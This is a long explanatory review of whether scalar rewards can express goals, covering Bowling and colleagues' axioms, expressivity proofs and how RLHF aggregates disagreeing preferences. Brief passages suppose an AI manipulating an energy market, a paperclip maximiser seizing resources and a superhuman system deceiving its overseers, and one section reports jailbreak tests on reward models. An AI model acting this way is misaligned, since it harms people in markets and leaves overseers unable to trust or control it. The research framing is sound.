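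Their second argument is about evolution as a whole. Grass and grasshoppers both survive, and nothing ranks one above the other, so they conclude that evolution's outcomes have no complete ordering for a scalar to represent. That may be true of species, but it doesn't follow that an individual grasshopper can't rank its own options, and the reward hypothesis concerns the goals of an agent. Hamidi and Deacon say they are not contesting the hypothesis on its own terms.

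Hamidi and Deacon cite 2024 work by Lee and colleagues as experimental support, in which individual dopamine neurons carried different errors for different features instead of one uniform signal. This counts against the idea that dopamine broadcasts a single error, but it is compatible with scalar choice. A brain could learn about features separately and add up the results when it decides, as the agent with separate values does.

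They also cite Dulberg and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that agents made of several competing "selves", each with its own objective, outperformed single-reward agents in complex, changing environments. That result bears on how to build a good learner, since splitting a goal into parts can make it easier to learn even when one number can fully express it. Vamplew and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which dividing a scalar reward into several related ones helped the learner.

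In the AIhub interview, Sutton compared keeping a temperature steady, as a body does, with maximising reward. He said that both are ways of acting on the world, but that they can also look like opposites. A thermostat is told what to do and works to reduce an error to zero, whereas a reward maximiser has to find out what to do and is never finished.

### The risk of maximising one thing

Vamplew and colleagues worry about that lack of a stopping point in very capable systems. They compare the pebble collector with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. Silver and colleagues present the pebble collector's growing abilities as an attraction of their approach and don't discuss the danger. A less extreme case is a program that trades a household's solar power. It might earn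 more by submitting bluff bids or manipulating the market, and a reward based only on cost and comfort wouldn't penalise it for doing so.

A designer could subtract a penalty for market manipulation and still have a scalar reward. The danger in these examples comes from an aim that the reward omits, and a vector reward can omit it too. *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* suggests, as a possible safeguard, allowing an action only if every component of the reward favours it, but this rule gives no protection against harm that no component measures.

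A commenter on the post by Vamplew and colleagues raised a similar point, asking what splitting the reward into several channels would add when an AI system needs so much other information about human values. The authors replied that influential researchers were proposing to build AGI with reinforcement learning, so it mattered how those researchers specified the reward. They also said that channels can carry information from other methods. For example, one channel could be based on a set of ethical rules and another on a rival set, and the agent could look for a compromise when the two conflict.

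They believe that people will make fewer mistakes writing separate rewards and a utility function than writing one complicated scalar. In their own experiments on avoiding side effects, tuning a single-objective agent to behave safely was much harder on some problems than tuning a multi-objective one. This supports the claim only for those problems, where the researchers already knew which side effects to measure.

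Separate objectives may be more useful for noticing that a decision is unusual. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory. The control system recognises the parrot as an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damage to products. If it keeps these objectives separate and tracks its uncertainty about them, it can ask a person or shut down. A scalar agent could also learn to stop when it is uncertain about its total reward, but it couldn't report which trade-off was unfamiliar. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a superhuman system might still deceive its overseers and that their approach would not guarantee control over it.

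### Later positions

Later work on both sides has been more cautious. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes the vector approach for aligning AI with several sets of values, and says that separate objectives "may aid" in producing behaviour that would be difficult or impossible to get from a scalar reward.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues want researchers to abandon two of the dogmas entirely: the focus on environments at the expense of agents, and the view that learning ends when an agent finds a solution. They don't want to abandon the third, the reward hypothesis, but they ask anyone who writes down a reward to check whether the goal meets the conditions that a scalar imposes.

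One doubt Abel and colleagues raise concerns values that people may be unable to compare, such as happiness and justice. They borrow an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang: a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. A defender of scalar reward can reply that an agent forced to choose will pick something, but that choice doesn't show that the person who set the goal considered the two values comparable. They suggest that researchers also consider open-ended goals and goals stated as constraints or logical conditions.

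Hamidi and Deacon ask instead where goals come from. An engineer supplies a machine's reward. Theories of motivation trace an animal's rewards to the levels of temperature, salt or sugar that its body maintains, and attribute those levels to evolution. In their view, adding curiosity or a similar built-in motive to a machine doesn't give it goals of its own, because this replaces one human-designed objective with another. The same objection applies to a vector reward, since somebody has to choose its entries.

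## 2021 to 2026: proofs of which preferences a scalar reward can express

The dispute over *Reward is Enough* relied largely on examples such as pebble collectors and hungry animals. Mathematics can answer the narrower question of which preferences a sum of scalar rewards can reproduce exactly. In 2021, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* described simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. In 2023, Bowling and colleagues listed five axioms that a preference must satisfy for a Markov reward to express it.

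### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues interpret the "goals and purposes" in Sutton's hypothesis as preferences over histories. A history is a sequence of observations and actions, such as everything a taxi senses and does on one trip. Because chance affects which history occurs, the preferences apply to lotteries, which assign probabilities to histories.

This definition doesn't mention the environment. A taxi's owner can prefer quiet trips to noisy ones without knowing the roads. An environment and a policy together produce a lottery over histories, so a ranking of lotteries also ranks policies.

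Some tasks never end, so the definition must also cover histories that keep growing. One policy counts as at least as good as another if, from some moment on, its history so far is always at least as good as the other's. A savings plan that lags for ten years and leads from then on is the better plan. If two plans never stop overtaking each other, neither counts as better.

The definition of a cumulative sum is similarly broad. Each transition t (an observation and the action that follows it) has a reward r(t) and its own discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, which multiplies the value of everything that comes later. If the discount is always 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. A constant discount below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and a discount of 0 ends an episode by making later events irrelevant.

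### The five axioms

Completeness requires that a person be able to compare every pair of lotteries. For example, someone offered an apple or a banana must either prefer one or be equally happy with either.

Transitivity rules out cyclical preferences. Someone who prefers the train to the bus and the bus to walking must also prefer the train to walking. A traveller who instead preferred walking to the train might pay a little for each switch and end up with the original option and less money.

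Independence requires that mixing the same outcome into two options, at the same odds, doesn't change which one a person prefers. If they prefer an apple to a banana, they must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. The same holds if both tosses use the same biased coin.

Someone may prefer a sunny picnic to the cinema, and the cinema to a picnic in the rain. Continuity then requires that at some chance of sunshine, perhaps 70%, they are indifferent between planning a picnic and going to the cinema.

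Temporal γ-indifference, the axiom that Bowling and colleagues added to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four, concerns how an event affects the value of what follows. Suppose a diner prefers curry to soup, and either meal may come after an hour's wait. The diner can choose between two coin tosses:

- Heads brings a wait and then curry, and tails brings soup at once.
- Heads brings a wait and then soup, and tails brings curry at once.

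If the discount for waiting is 1, the diner must be indifferent between these tosses. Both give the same chance of a wait and the same chance of each meal, and the diner must not care which meal the wait delays. With a discount below 1, the odds have to change. In general, the axiom requires indifference between these two lotteries, where t·A means that event t happens first and A follows:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
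- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

If u is the diner's utility, this condition is the same as

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

An event can therefore shrink the difference in value between two possible futures, but it must shrink all such differences by the same proportion and can't reverse any of them. Suppose curry is worth 10, soup is worth 4, and waiting gives a reward of −1 and has a discount of 0.5. Curry after a wait is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, and soup after a wait is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. The wait halves the difference from 6 to 3.

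### The theorem

Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward with a discount for each transition can represent a preference if and only if the preference satisfies all five axioms.

One direction of the proof takes only a few lines. The first four axioms guarantee a utility u for histories, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Set the utility of the empty history, in which nothing has happened, to 0, and let r(t) be the utility of a history that contains only t. Now apply the equation above, with any history h as A and the empty history as B:

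u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

This has the same form as the Bellman equation. The rewards are unique except for their unit. Their zero point is no longer arbitrary, because the empty history fixes it.

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that constructs the reward and discounts from comparisons. It sorts histories of one or two transitions and searches for break-even points to find their utilities. It then calculates each transition's discount from the utility of that transition occurring once and twice in a row. If a transition is worth 10 once and 19 twice in a row, its discount is 19/10 − 1 = 0.9. The formula divides by the transition's value, so a transition worth 0 would need a different comparison.

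The theorem extends earlier work. Bowling and colleagues credit Pitis (2019), *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, with the first analysis of the usual objectives of reinforcement learning in terms of decision theory. Pitis showed that a fixed discount can't capture every preference that might count as rational, and gave three further axioms under which the discount may depend on the state and action. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) then gave axioms for preferences over sequences of states in a Markov environment.

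One of their axioms, memorylessness, requires that an event not change the preference order among the futures that can follow it. Given the other four axioms, Bowling and colleagues show that memorylessness is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference if discounts above 1 are also allowed. A stronger axiom, additivity, makes every discount equal to 1, so the return is a plain sum of rewards.

Researchers have continued to vary the axioms. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives a reward and a discount for each state and action from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms plus other conditions, including dynamic consistency. It uses them to study agents that choose randomly but are more likely to pick better actions. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) allows preferences to depend on the whole history. It requires a person's present preferences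 to agree with their future ones, and calculates utility step by step using rules for time and risk that can also depend on the history.

### Four axioms already give a scalar

A preference that satisfies only the first four axioms still has a scalar reward. After history h, the reward for transition t can be the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or designer with limited computing power may be unable to compute this reward, because it can depend on the whole history.

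Representing a goal by one number is a weaker requirement than representing it by a number that depends only on the latest step. If a goal violates only temporal γ-indifference, a scalar can represent it once the agent or designer keeps the right record of the past. Such a record doesn't help if the goal violates completeness, transitivity, independence or continuity, because then no scalar utility for whole histories has expected values that rank the options as the goal does.

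### A preference for variety

Suppose a canteen robot cooks either rice or pasta at lunch and again at dinner, and its state includes only the time of day. The owner wants two different dishes, in either order. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* presents the same problem abstractly, as a task in which an agent must act differently in two states.

Let L_r and L_p be the rewards for rice and pasta at lunch, and D_r and D_p the rewards at dinner.

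| Menu | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Rice, then pasta | L_r + D_p | Yes |
| Pasta, then rice | L_p + D_r | Yes |
| Rice twice | L_r + D_r | No |
| Pasta twice | L_p + D_p | No |

If both acceptable menus are optimal, rice and pasta must both be optimal at each meal, so all four menus are optimal. Even if the acceptable menus have different totals, they can't both score higher than both of the others, because the two acceptable totals have the same sum as the other two, L_r + L_p + D_r + D_p.

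The task violates temporal γ-indifference. After rice for lunch, the owner prefers pasta for dinner, so the axiom implies that a pasta dinner, considered alone, is better than a rice dinner. After pasta for lunch, the owner prefers rice for dinner, so the axiom also implies the opposite, which is a contradiction.

Adding memory to the state solves the problem. If the state at dinner includes what the robot cooked for lunch, the designer can give a reward of 1 for cooking the other dish and 0 for repeating it. Bowling and colleagues credit a 2022 follow-up by Abel and others with a simple procedure for constructing such states. They also point out that the designer may observe more than the agent, so the record of lunch could be kept in the designer's system instead of the robot's state. But if the robot sees only "dinner time", the same dish would sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0, and the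 robot couldn't observe why.

### How common are inexpressible tasks?

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, it proves that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no reward that depends only on position and action can make exactly these four better than all others.

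The result doesn't hold in every environment, although *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates it as if it did. In an environment with one state and two actions, for example, a reward can make either action better or make them equal, which covers every possible set of acceptable policies.

Whether a reward can express a task can also depend on whether all acceptable policies must score equally or must only score higher than the unacceptable ones. Suppose the canteen's owner wants rice at least once a day. If the three acceptable menus must have the same total, rice and pasta must earn equal rewards at each meal, so pasta at both meals gets that total too. If the acceptable menus must only score higher than pasta at both meals, a reward of 1 for rice and 0 for pasta works. Rice at both meals then scores 2, the two mixed menus score 1 and pasta at both meals scores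 0. A robot that maximises this reward will cook rice at both meals every day, even though the mixed menus are also acceptable.

Another counterexample in the paper shows little about what reward can express. The task requires the agent to choose a particular action in a state it never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce identical histories, so no reward can separate them. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference over what happens, which excludes such tasks.

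The paper's algorithms for constructing rewards calculate how often each policy visits each state and takes each action. Expected return is the sum of rewards weighted by these frequencies, so the requirement that good policies earn a higher return than bad ones becomes a set of linear inequalities. Linear programming, a standard method, either solves them or shows that no solution exists. The algorithms are efficient only if rewards can take any value. If rewards must come from a limited list of values, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

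To estimate how often tasks are expressible, the researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Inexpressible tasks therefore don't arise only in specially constructed examples. The experiment doesn't show how many of people's actual goals are inexpressible, since few people would want a random set of policies.

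Another experiment used a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. The researchers accepted only two policies, both very cautious near the fire. Q-learning soon learned one of the two when it used a scalar reward from their algorithm. With the standard reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different policies outside the accepted two.

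The paper also proves that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to choose a suitable reward.

### A limit on an average

Constrained MDPs violate a different axiom. Bowling and colleagues describe an environment in which an agent chooses L or R twice. Each of the four histories has a total for a main reward, r₁, and a secondary reward, r₂:

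| History | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the expected value of r₁ while keeping the expected value of r₂ at 0 or above. For example, r₁ could be a workshop's daily profit and r₂ the daily change in its emissions allowance, which is positive on clean days and negative on dirty days. Any lottery that respects the limit is better than any lottery that breaks it.

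Compare LL with an even chance of RL or RR, and then combine each of them with RR in equal parts:

| Lottery | Expected r₁ | Expected r₂ | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ RL + ½ RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| LL | 1 | −1 | No |
| ¼ RL + ¾ RR, after adding RR to the RL–RR lottery | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| ½ LL + ½ RR, after adding RR to LL | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

Before RR is added, the RL–RR lottery is better because LL breaks the limit. After RR is added, both options stay within the limit, and the one containing LL gives more reward. Adding the same outcome in the same proportion to both options has reversed the preference, which violates the independence axiom. This happens because the limit applies to the average, so RR, which is below the limit, can offset LL's excess.

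Constrained goals can also violate continuity, but Bowling and colleagues' example doesn't show this. They take RR as the worst of three options and say that it breaks the limit, although their table gives it an r₂ of 1. They also combine the middle and worst options, whereas continuity concerns combinations of the best and worst.

A valid counterexample to continuity uses LL as the worst option. The best option is ½ RL + ½ RR, with expected totals of 0.5 and 0, and the middle option is ½ LR + ½ RR, with expected totals of 0 and 0. If the best option is chosen with probability p and LL otherwise, the expected r₂ is −(1 − p). This mixture therefore violates the limit and is worse than the middle option whenever p is below 1, but it is better at p = 1. Continuity fails because no value of p makes the two equally good.

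Independence and continuity are among the first four axioms, so an agent can't turn this goal into maximising an expected scalar by remembering the past. Hamidi and Deacon's argument about foraging animals with a risk limit depends on the same result.

### Absolute priorities

A strict priority for safety violates continuity but can satisfy independence. Hausner's theorem represents such a preference with a list of utilities compared in dictionary order, but it doesn't determine how many utilities the list needs. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a condition under which two are enough. The condition is that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every completely safe one. Preferences among safe lotteries still satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

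A safe outcome then has utility (0, x), where x is its ordinary scalar utility, and the unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0). Suppose one plan has a 0.99 probability of a safe outcome with scalar utility 5, and another has a 0.98 probability of a safe outcome with scalar utility 1,000. Their expected utilities are (−0.01, 4.95) and (−0.02, 980). The first plan is better because −0.01 is larger than −0.02, despite the difference of about 975 in the second entry.

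Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to sequences of events. A preference that satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and memorylessness can be represented by a vector reward for each event and a recursion like the one Bowling and colleagues found. The discount becomes a matrix, which lets an objective affect lower-priority objectives but not higher-priority ones.

As in ordinary MDPs, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal for these tasks from every starting point, as long as each objective's own discount is below 1. In a constrained MDP, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, which constrained goals violate and these priorities satisfy.

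They acknowledge that absolute priorities are appropriate only when people would accept no trade-off, which may be uncommon, and that a simpler scalar reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment. Suppose a designer has to rank a finite list of policies whose crash probabilities are either equal or differ by at least 1 in 10,000, and whose other expected rewards differ by at most 50. Any crash penalty above 500,000 then ranks them exactly as a strict priority on avoiding crashes would. But the penalty could fail in a new environment where the differences in risk are smaller. So a preference can violate an axiom in general and still be represented by a scalar reward in a particular task.

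### What other formalisms can express

According to Bowling and colleagues, Miura proved in 2022 that vector Markov rewards, which keep a separate total for each objective, are strictly more expressive than scalar ones in MDPs. They add that the extra expressiveness comes from violating at least one of the axioms.

The canteen illustrates both points. Let one reward count rice dishes and another count pasta dishes, and require an expected total of at least 1 for each. Among the four fixed menus, only the two varied ones qualify. But a robot that tosses a coin each morning to decide between cooking rice twice and pasta twice also averages one of each, so it qualifies without ever serving a varied menu. Here too, randomising between two unacceptable options produces an acceptable one, so independence fails. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* considers only policies that don't randomise,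 and for those the two counts correctly separate the varied menus from the others.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares Markov rewards with other ways of stating goals. One is limit-average reward, which ranks policies by their average reward per step over an endless future. Another is linear temporal logic, which uses formulas such as "eventually reach the goal" that a history either satisfies or doesn't. A third is the reward machine, which keeps a record of relevant past events and bases the reward on it.

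None of Markov rewards, limit-average rewards and logical formulas can express everything the other two can. A Markov reward or a logical formula can favour an agent that visits a certain place once, in an environment where limit-average reward can't. For example, if a taxi takes either a scenic or a plain road and then stays parked forever, the choice of road has no effect on the long-run average. When neither the policy nor the environment involves chance, a policy either satisfies a logical formula or doesn't, so the formula can't put three policies in order. Markov rewards can't express the preference for variety, but logical formulas and reward machines can.

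In a table of goal formalisms, Abel and Ho list limit-average reward and constrained, lexicographic and risk-sensitive goals as more expressive than Markov reward. The scenic road shows that "more expressive" can't mean that limit-average reward expresses everything a Markov reward can. The comparison also depends on how the Markov reward is discounted. Bowling and colleagues allow a discount of 1 and compare policies by whose total reward stays higher after some point, so a policy with a higher long-run average always ranks higher.

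Abel and Ho compare reward to the grammar of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two different reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies the same way. Abel and Ho think researchers have explored only a few of the possible rules for connecting rewards to preferences, and they leave open which axioms goals should satisfy. They also point out that efficient computation, not just expressive power, is a reason to choose a formalism.

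### When violating an axiom is a mistake

The theorem doesn't show that people should satisfy the axioms. A preference may violate them because the goal was badly stated, or because it reflects something a person reasonably wants.

A variance penalty often states the goal badly. The earlier example from Bowling and colleagues subtracts four times the variance from the average return, so a certain return of 1 scores higher than an even chance of 1 or 2. The agent would refuse a free chance to gain an extra point. This violates independence, because the agent prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1 but reverses that preference when each is mixed evenly with a certain 1. A utility that rises more slowly at higher returns also makes the agent cautious, but satisfies independence.

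Bowling and colleagues say their variance example fails because it violates temporal γ-indifference, and that adding memory to the state overcomes this. With memory, a reward can make the best policy optimal, but because the example also violates the independence axiom, no expected scalar can reproduce the variance penalty's whole ranking.

Bowling and colleagues offer a test for constrained goals, called sequential consistency, that they consider harder to reject than independence. It requires that the best way to continue after a given history not depend on events that could have happened but didn't. Constrained MDPs fail this test. Suppose the workshop can choose its method on a random half of all days and has to use a fixed method on the others. If the fixed method is clean, it earns spare allowance, so the workshop should run dirty when it can choose, but if the fixed method is dirty,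 it should run clean. Its best choice on a day when it can choose therefore depends on what it would have done that day if it couldn't.

This looks like a mistake if there is only one day, but it is reasonable if the limit covers a whole year, because the other days then actually happen and use up or add to the allowance. The designer could treat the year as a single history and penalise any year that ends over its limit. That goal has a scalar utility and can satisfy independence, provided the agent keeps a running total. But it limits each year's actual total, whereas the constrained MDP limits only the expected total, so some years can exceed the limit.

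Completeness is the hardest axiom to defend as a requirement on people. Bowling and colleagues cite Chang's discussion of virtues such as justice and mercy, which may not be comparable. A small improvement to one option can help distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. Suppose a city council can't decide between funding a hospice and funding a library. If it considered the two equally good, an extra €1,000 for the library should make it choose the library. If it still can't decide, it was not indifferent between them. A scalar can't represent this, because two equal numbers become unequal as soon as one of them increases.

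The council could still use a scalar reward that agrees with every comparison it can make. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* uses this weaker standard for partial rankings, requiring the reward to respect only the comparisons the designer specified. But the reward also ranks the pairs the designer left unranked, so an agent that maximises it will choose between the hospice and the library without reporting that the council had no preference.

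Another objection is that people often violate the axioms in experiments, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. Their theorem applies if people can state their goals rationally, even if they don't act rationally. In their example, a person prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but after 100 days takes the $100 instead of waiting one more day for the $110. This person could still say which preference a savings program should follow.

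The reply is more convincing when a designer can state a goal and check it against the axioms than in RLHF, where the main evidence about the goal is people's choices. If those choices contain cycles or change with the circumstances, someone has to decide which express the goal and which are errors. A Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't make this distinction.

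## 2023 to 2026: what one reward model does with people who disagree

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms describe one person's preferences, but a chatbot's reward model is trained on the preferences of dozens or thousands of people. Even if each person satisfies every axiom, the theorem doesn't cover how to combine their preferences. Economists have studied that problem since the 1950s. Starting in 2023, AI researchers worked out which rule RLHF uses to combine preferences and tested how that rule affects people in the minority.

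### Arrow and Harsanyi

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which rules can combine several people's rankings into one group ranking. He required the rule to accept any set of individual rankings and always return a complete, transitive one. If everyone ranks one option above another, the group must too, and no single person may dictate the result. The group's order of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all these conditions.

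A pooled reward model gives every answer a score, so its ranking is complete and transitive. If people always choose according to their own rankings and compare all pairs equally often, the model also respects unanimity and has no dictator. By Arrow's theorem, it must then violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means its order of two answers can depend on how people rank a third. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the theorem to argue that no way of combining people's preferences is neutral. It concedes that Arrow's conditions don't transfer directly to RLHF, because he studied rankings of separate options, whereas RLHF fits continuous scores to choices that involve chance.

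In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group agrees with its members whenever they are unanimous. Under these assumptions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A defender of scalar reward can cite this result as a reason to represent many people's preferences with one number.

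The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Suppose Ann's utilities for a short and a long answer are 1 and 0, and Ben's are 0 and 1. With equal weights, the two answers tie. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 leaves his preferences unchanged, but the long answer now wins unless his weight is cut to a tenth of what it was. Someone has to decide how a unit of Ann's utility compares with a unit of Ben's, and the choices Ann and Ben make between answers give no information about that. In a pooled reward model, the weights depend partly on how many pairs each person labels. A contractor who labels 2,000 pairs has ten times as much influence as one who labels 200.

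The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a weighted sum ignores whether people had a fair chance. If Ann and Ben equally need a medicine and there is only one dose, many people would rather toss a coin than give it to Ann. With equal weights, the expected total is the same either way. Preferring the coin toss violates the independence axiom, which Harsanyi required the group's preferences to satisfy. Likewise, a chatbot that maximises such a sum scores no higher by dividing its answers between two equally large groups.

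### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples are who the person was, which instructions they followed, what day it was and whether they made a mistake.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proved that when hidden context affects the choices, the standard Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can give any option any score.

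Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Given any two answers, each person always chooses the one they rank higher.

| Answer | Share of wins against each rival | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.6 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 0.7 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.2 |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40, but B gets the highest score.

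The loss is lowest when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average real win rate. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their average win rates. In this example, the best fit puts B 0.31 above A and A 1.24 above C. The model then predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although people choose B only 40% of the time. It offsets this error by predicting that B beats C 82% of the time, when the real rate is 100%.

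Training magnifies the small lead. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often and the penalty for moving away from it has strength 0.1, the trained model gives B about 95% of the time.

B may well be the right choice. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last, so a host serving one dish to the whole group might pick B. Borda's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, favoured an option that beats every other head to head, which here is A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda's rule, including that it can pass over such an option. People can defend either rule, but RLHF's developers adopted Borda's as a by-product of choosing a formula for noisy judgements, not after weighing it against Condorcet's.

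The winner also depends on which answers people compare. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score, so adding C reverses the order of A and B. Arrow's last condition forbids this. Even with C included, A gets the top score if people compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs. An engineer who chooses which pairs to show can therefore change which group gets its favourite answer without knowing that the groups exist.

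Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences, a known weakness of Borda's rule. If the 60% pretended to rank the answers A, C, B, the average win rates would be 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, so their favourite, A, would win.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* attributes one limit of the comparison with voting to Dai and Fleisig (2024). An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can write an enormous number of answers, and the model changes while developers collect the data. The theorem describes an ideal case that real training only approximates.

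### Choices that hide strength of feeling

A developer might want the answer with the highest average utility. The table gives two sets of utilities, on a scale we assume everyone shares. Both sets produce the rankings in the example, and therefore the same choices.

| | Utilities of the 60% (A, B, C) | Utilities of the 40% (A, B, C) | Average (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.92, 0.46, 0.36 |
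| Second case | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60, 0.94, 0.20 |

A is best in the first case and B is best in the second, but the reward model scores B highest in both. It gets the order wrong in the first case even though, in every pair of answers, a majority prefers the one with the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist, and that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons like these, no matter how many it receives.

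The Borda count matches average utility if, for example, the hidden context affects every answer in the same way, like random noise with the same distribution for each. The match fails when an answer matters greatly to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, while the low-income users need the information to afford college. If 80% of users lose 1 point from reading it and 20% gain 20, the average user gains 3.2 points, but the Borda count favours leaving the information out because 80% of users prefer that.

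Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this loss of information can reduce average utility. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

In their model, each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry formula. Let k measure how reliably people choose the option they like better. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

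(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

RLHF's distortion can be higher, but it is at most the square of this number when there is no limit on how far the policy moves from the reference model.

| k | How often people choose an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

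The problem gets worse when people choose more reliably. Hesitation between options shows how weak a person's preference is. But someone who always chooses the option they slightly prefer looks the same as someone who strongly prefers it.

An example for k = 5 shows where the lower limit comes from. About 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The special answer therefore has an average utility of 0.20, against 0.08 for the rest. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer, and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so overall it wins half of its comparisons. The other answers also tie with each other, so a method that gets one comparison per person can only guess which answer is special.

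RLHF's guarantee disappears when training has to keep the policy close to a reference model. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, in which people mostly compare the first two with the third and seldom with each other. The fitted scores then mainly reflect how each of the first two did against the third, and they rank those two in the wrong order. Because the reference model almost never gives the third answer, the trained model has to choose between the first two and relies on that wrong ranking. In such cases the distortion grows exponentially with k. The construction requires that the answers people compare be distributed very differently from the answers the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two distributions match.

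These are worst cases, so they don't measure the loss in any real chatbot. They do show that RLHF's weakness is at least partly avoidable, because another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the lower limit even when the policy has to stay close to the reference model. The results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. In theory, its top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

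### Experiments with mixed judgements

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effects of hidden context on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For half of its comparisons, people were told to choose the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third model on both halves, without including which instructions applied to each comparison. They then gave the models one safe and one harmful answer to each of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

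| Reward model's training data | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with people on which answer is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores and a cautious rule | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row gives each answer a probability distribution over several possible scores. The cautious rule judges an answer by the score at the bottom 1% of its distribution, so an answer that is very helpful but perhaps harmful gets a low score. Without that rule, the same model scored the harmful answer higher in 32.1% of cases, more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement therefore came from the researchers' decision to weigh the bad possibilities heavily, which the distribution made possible.

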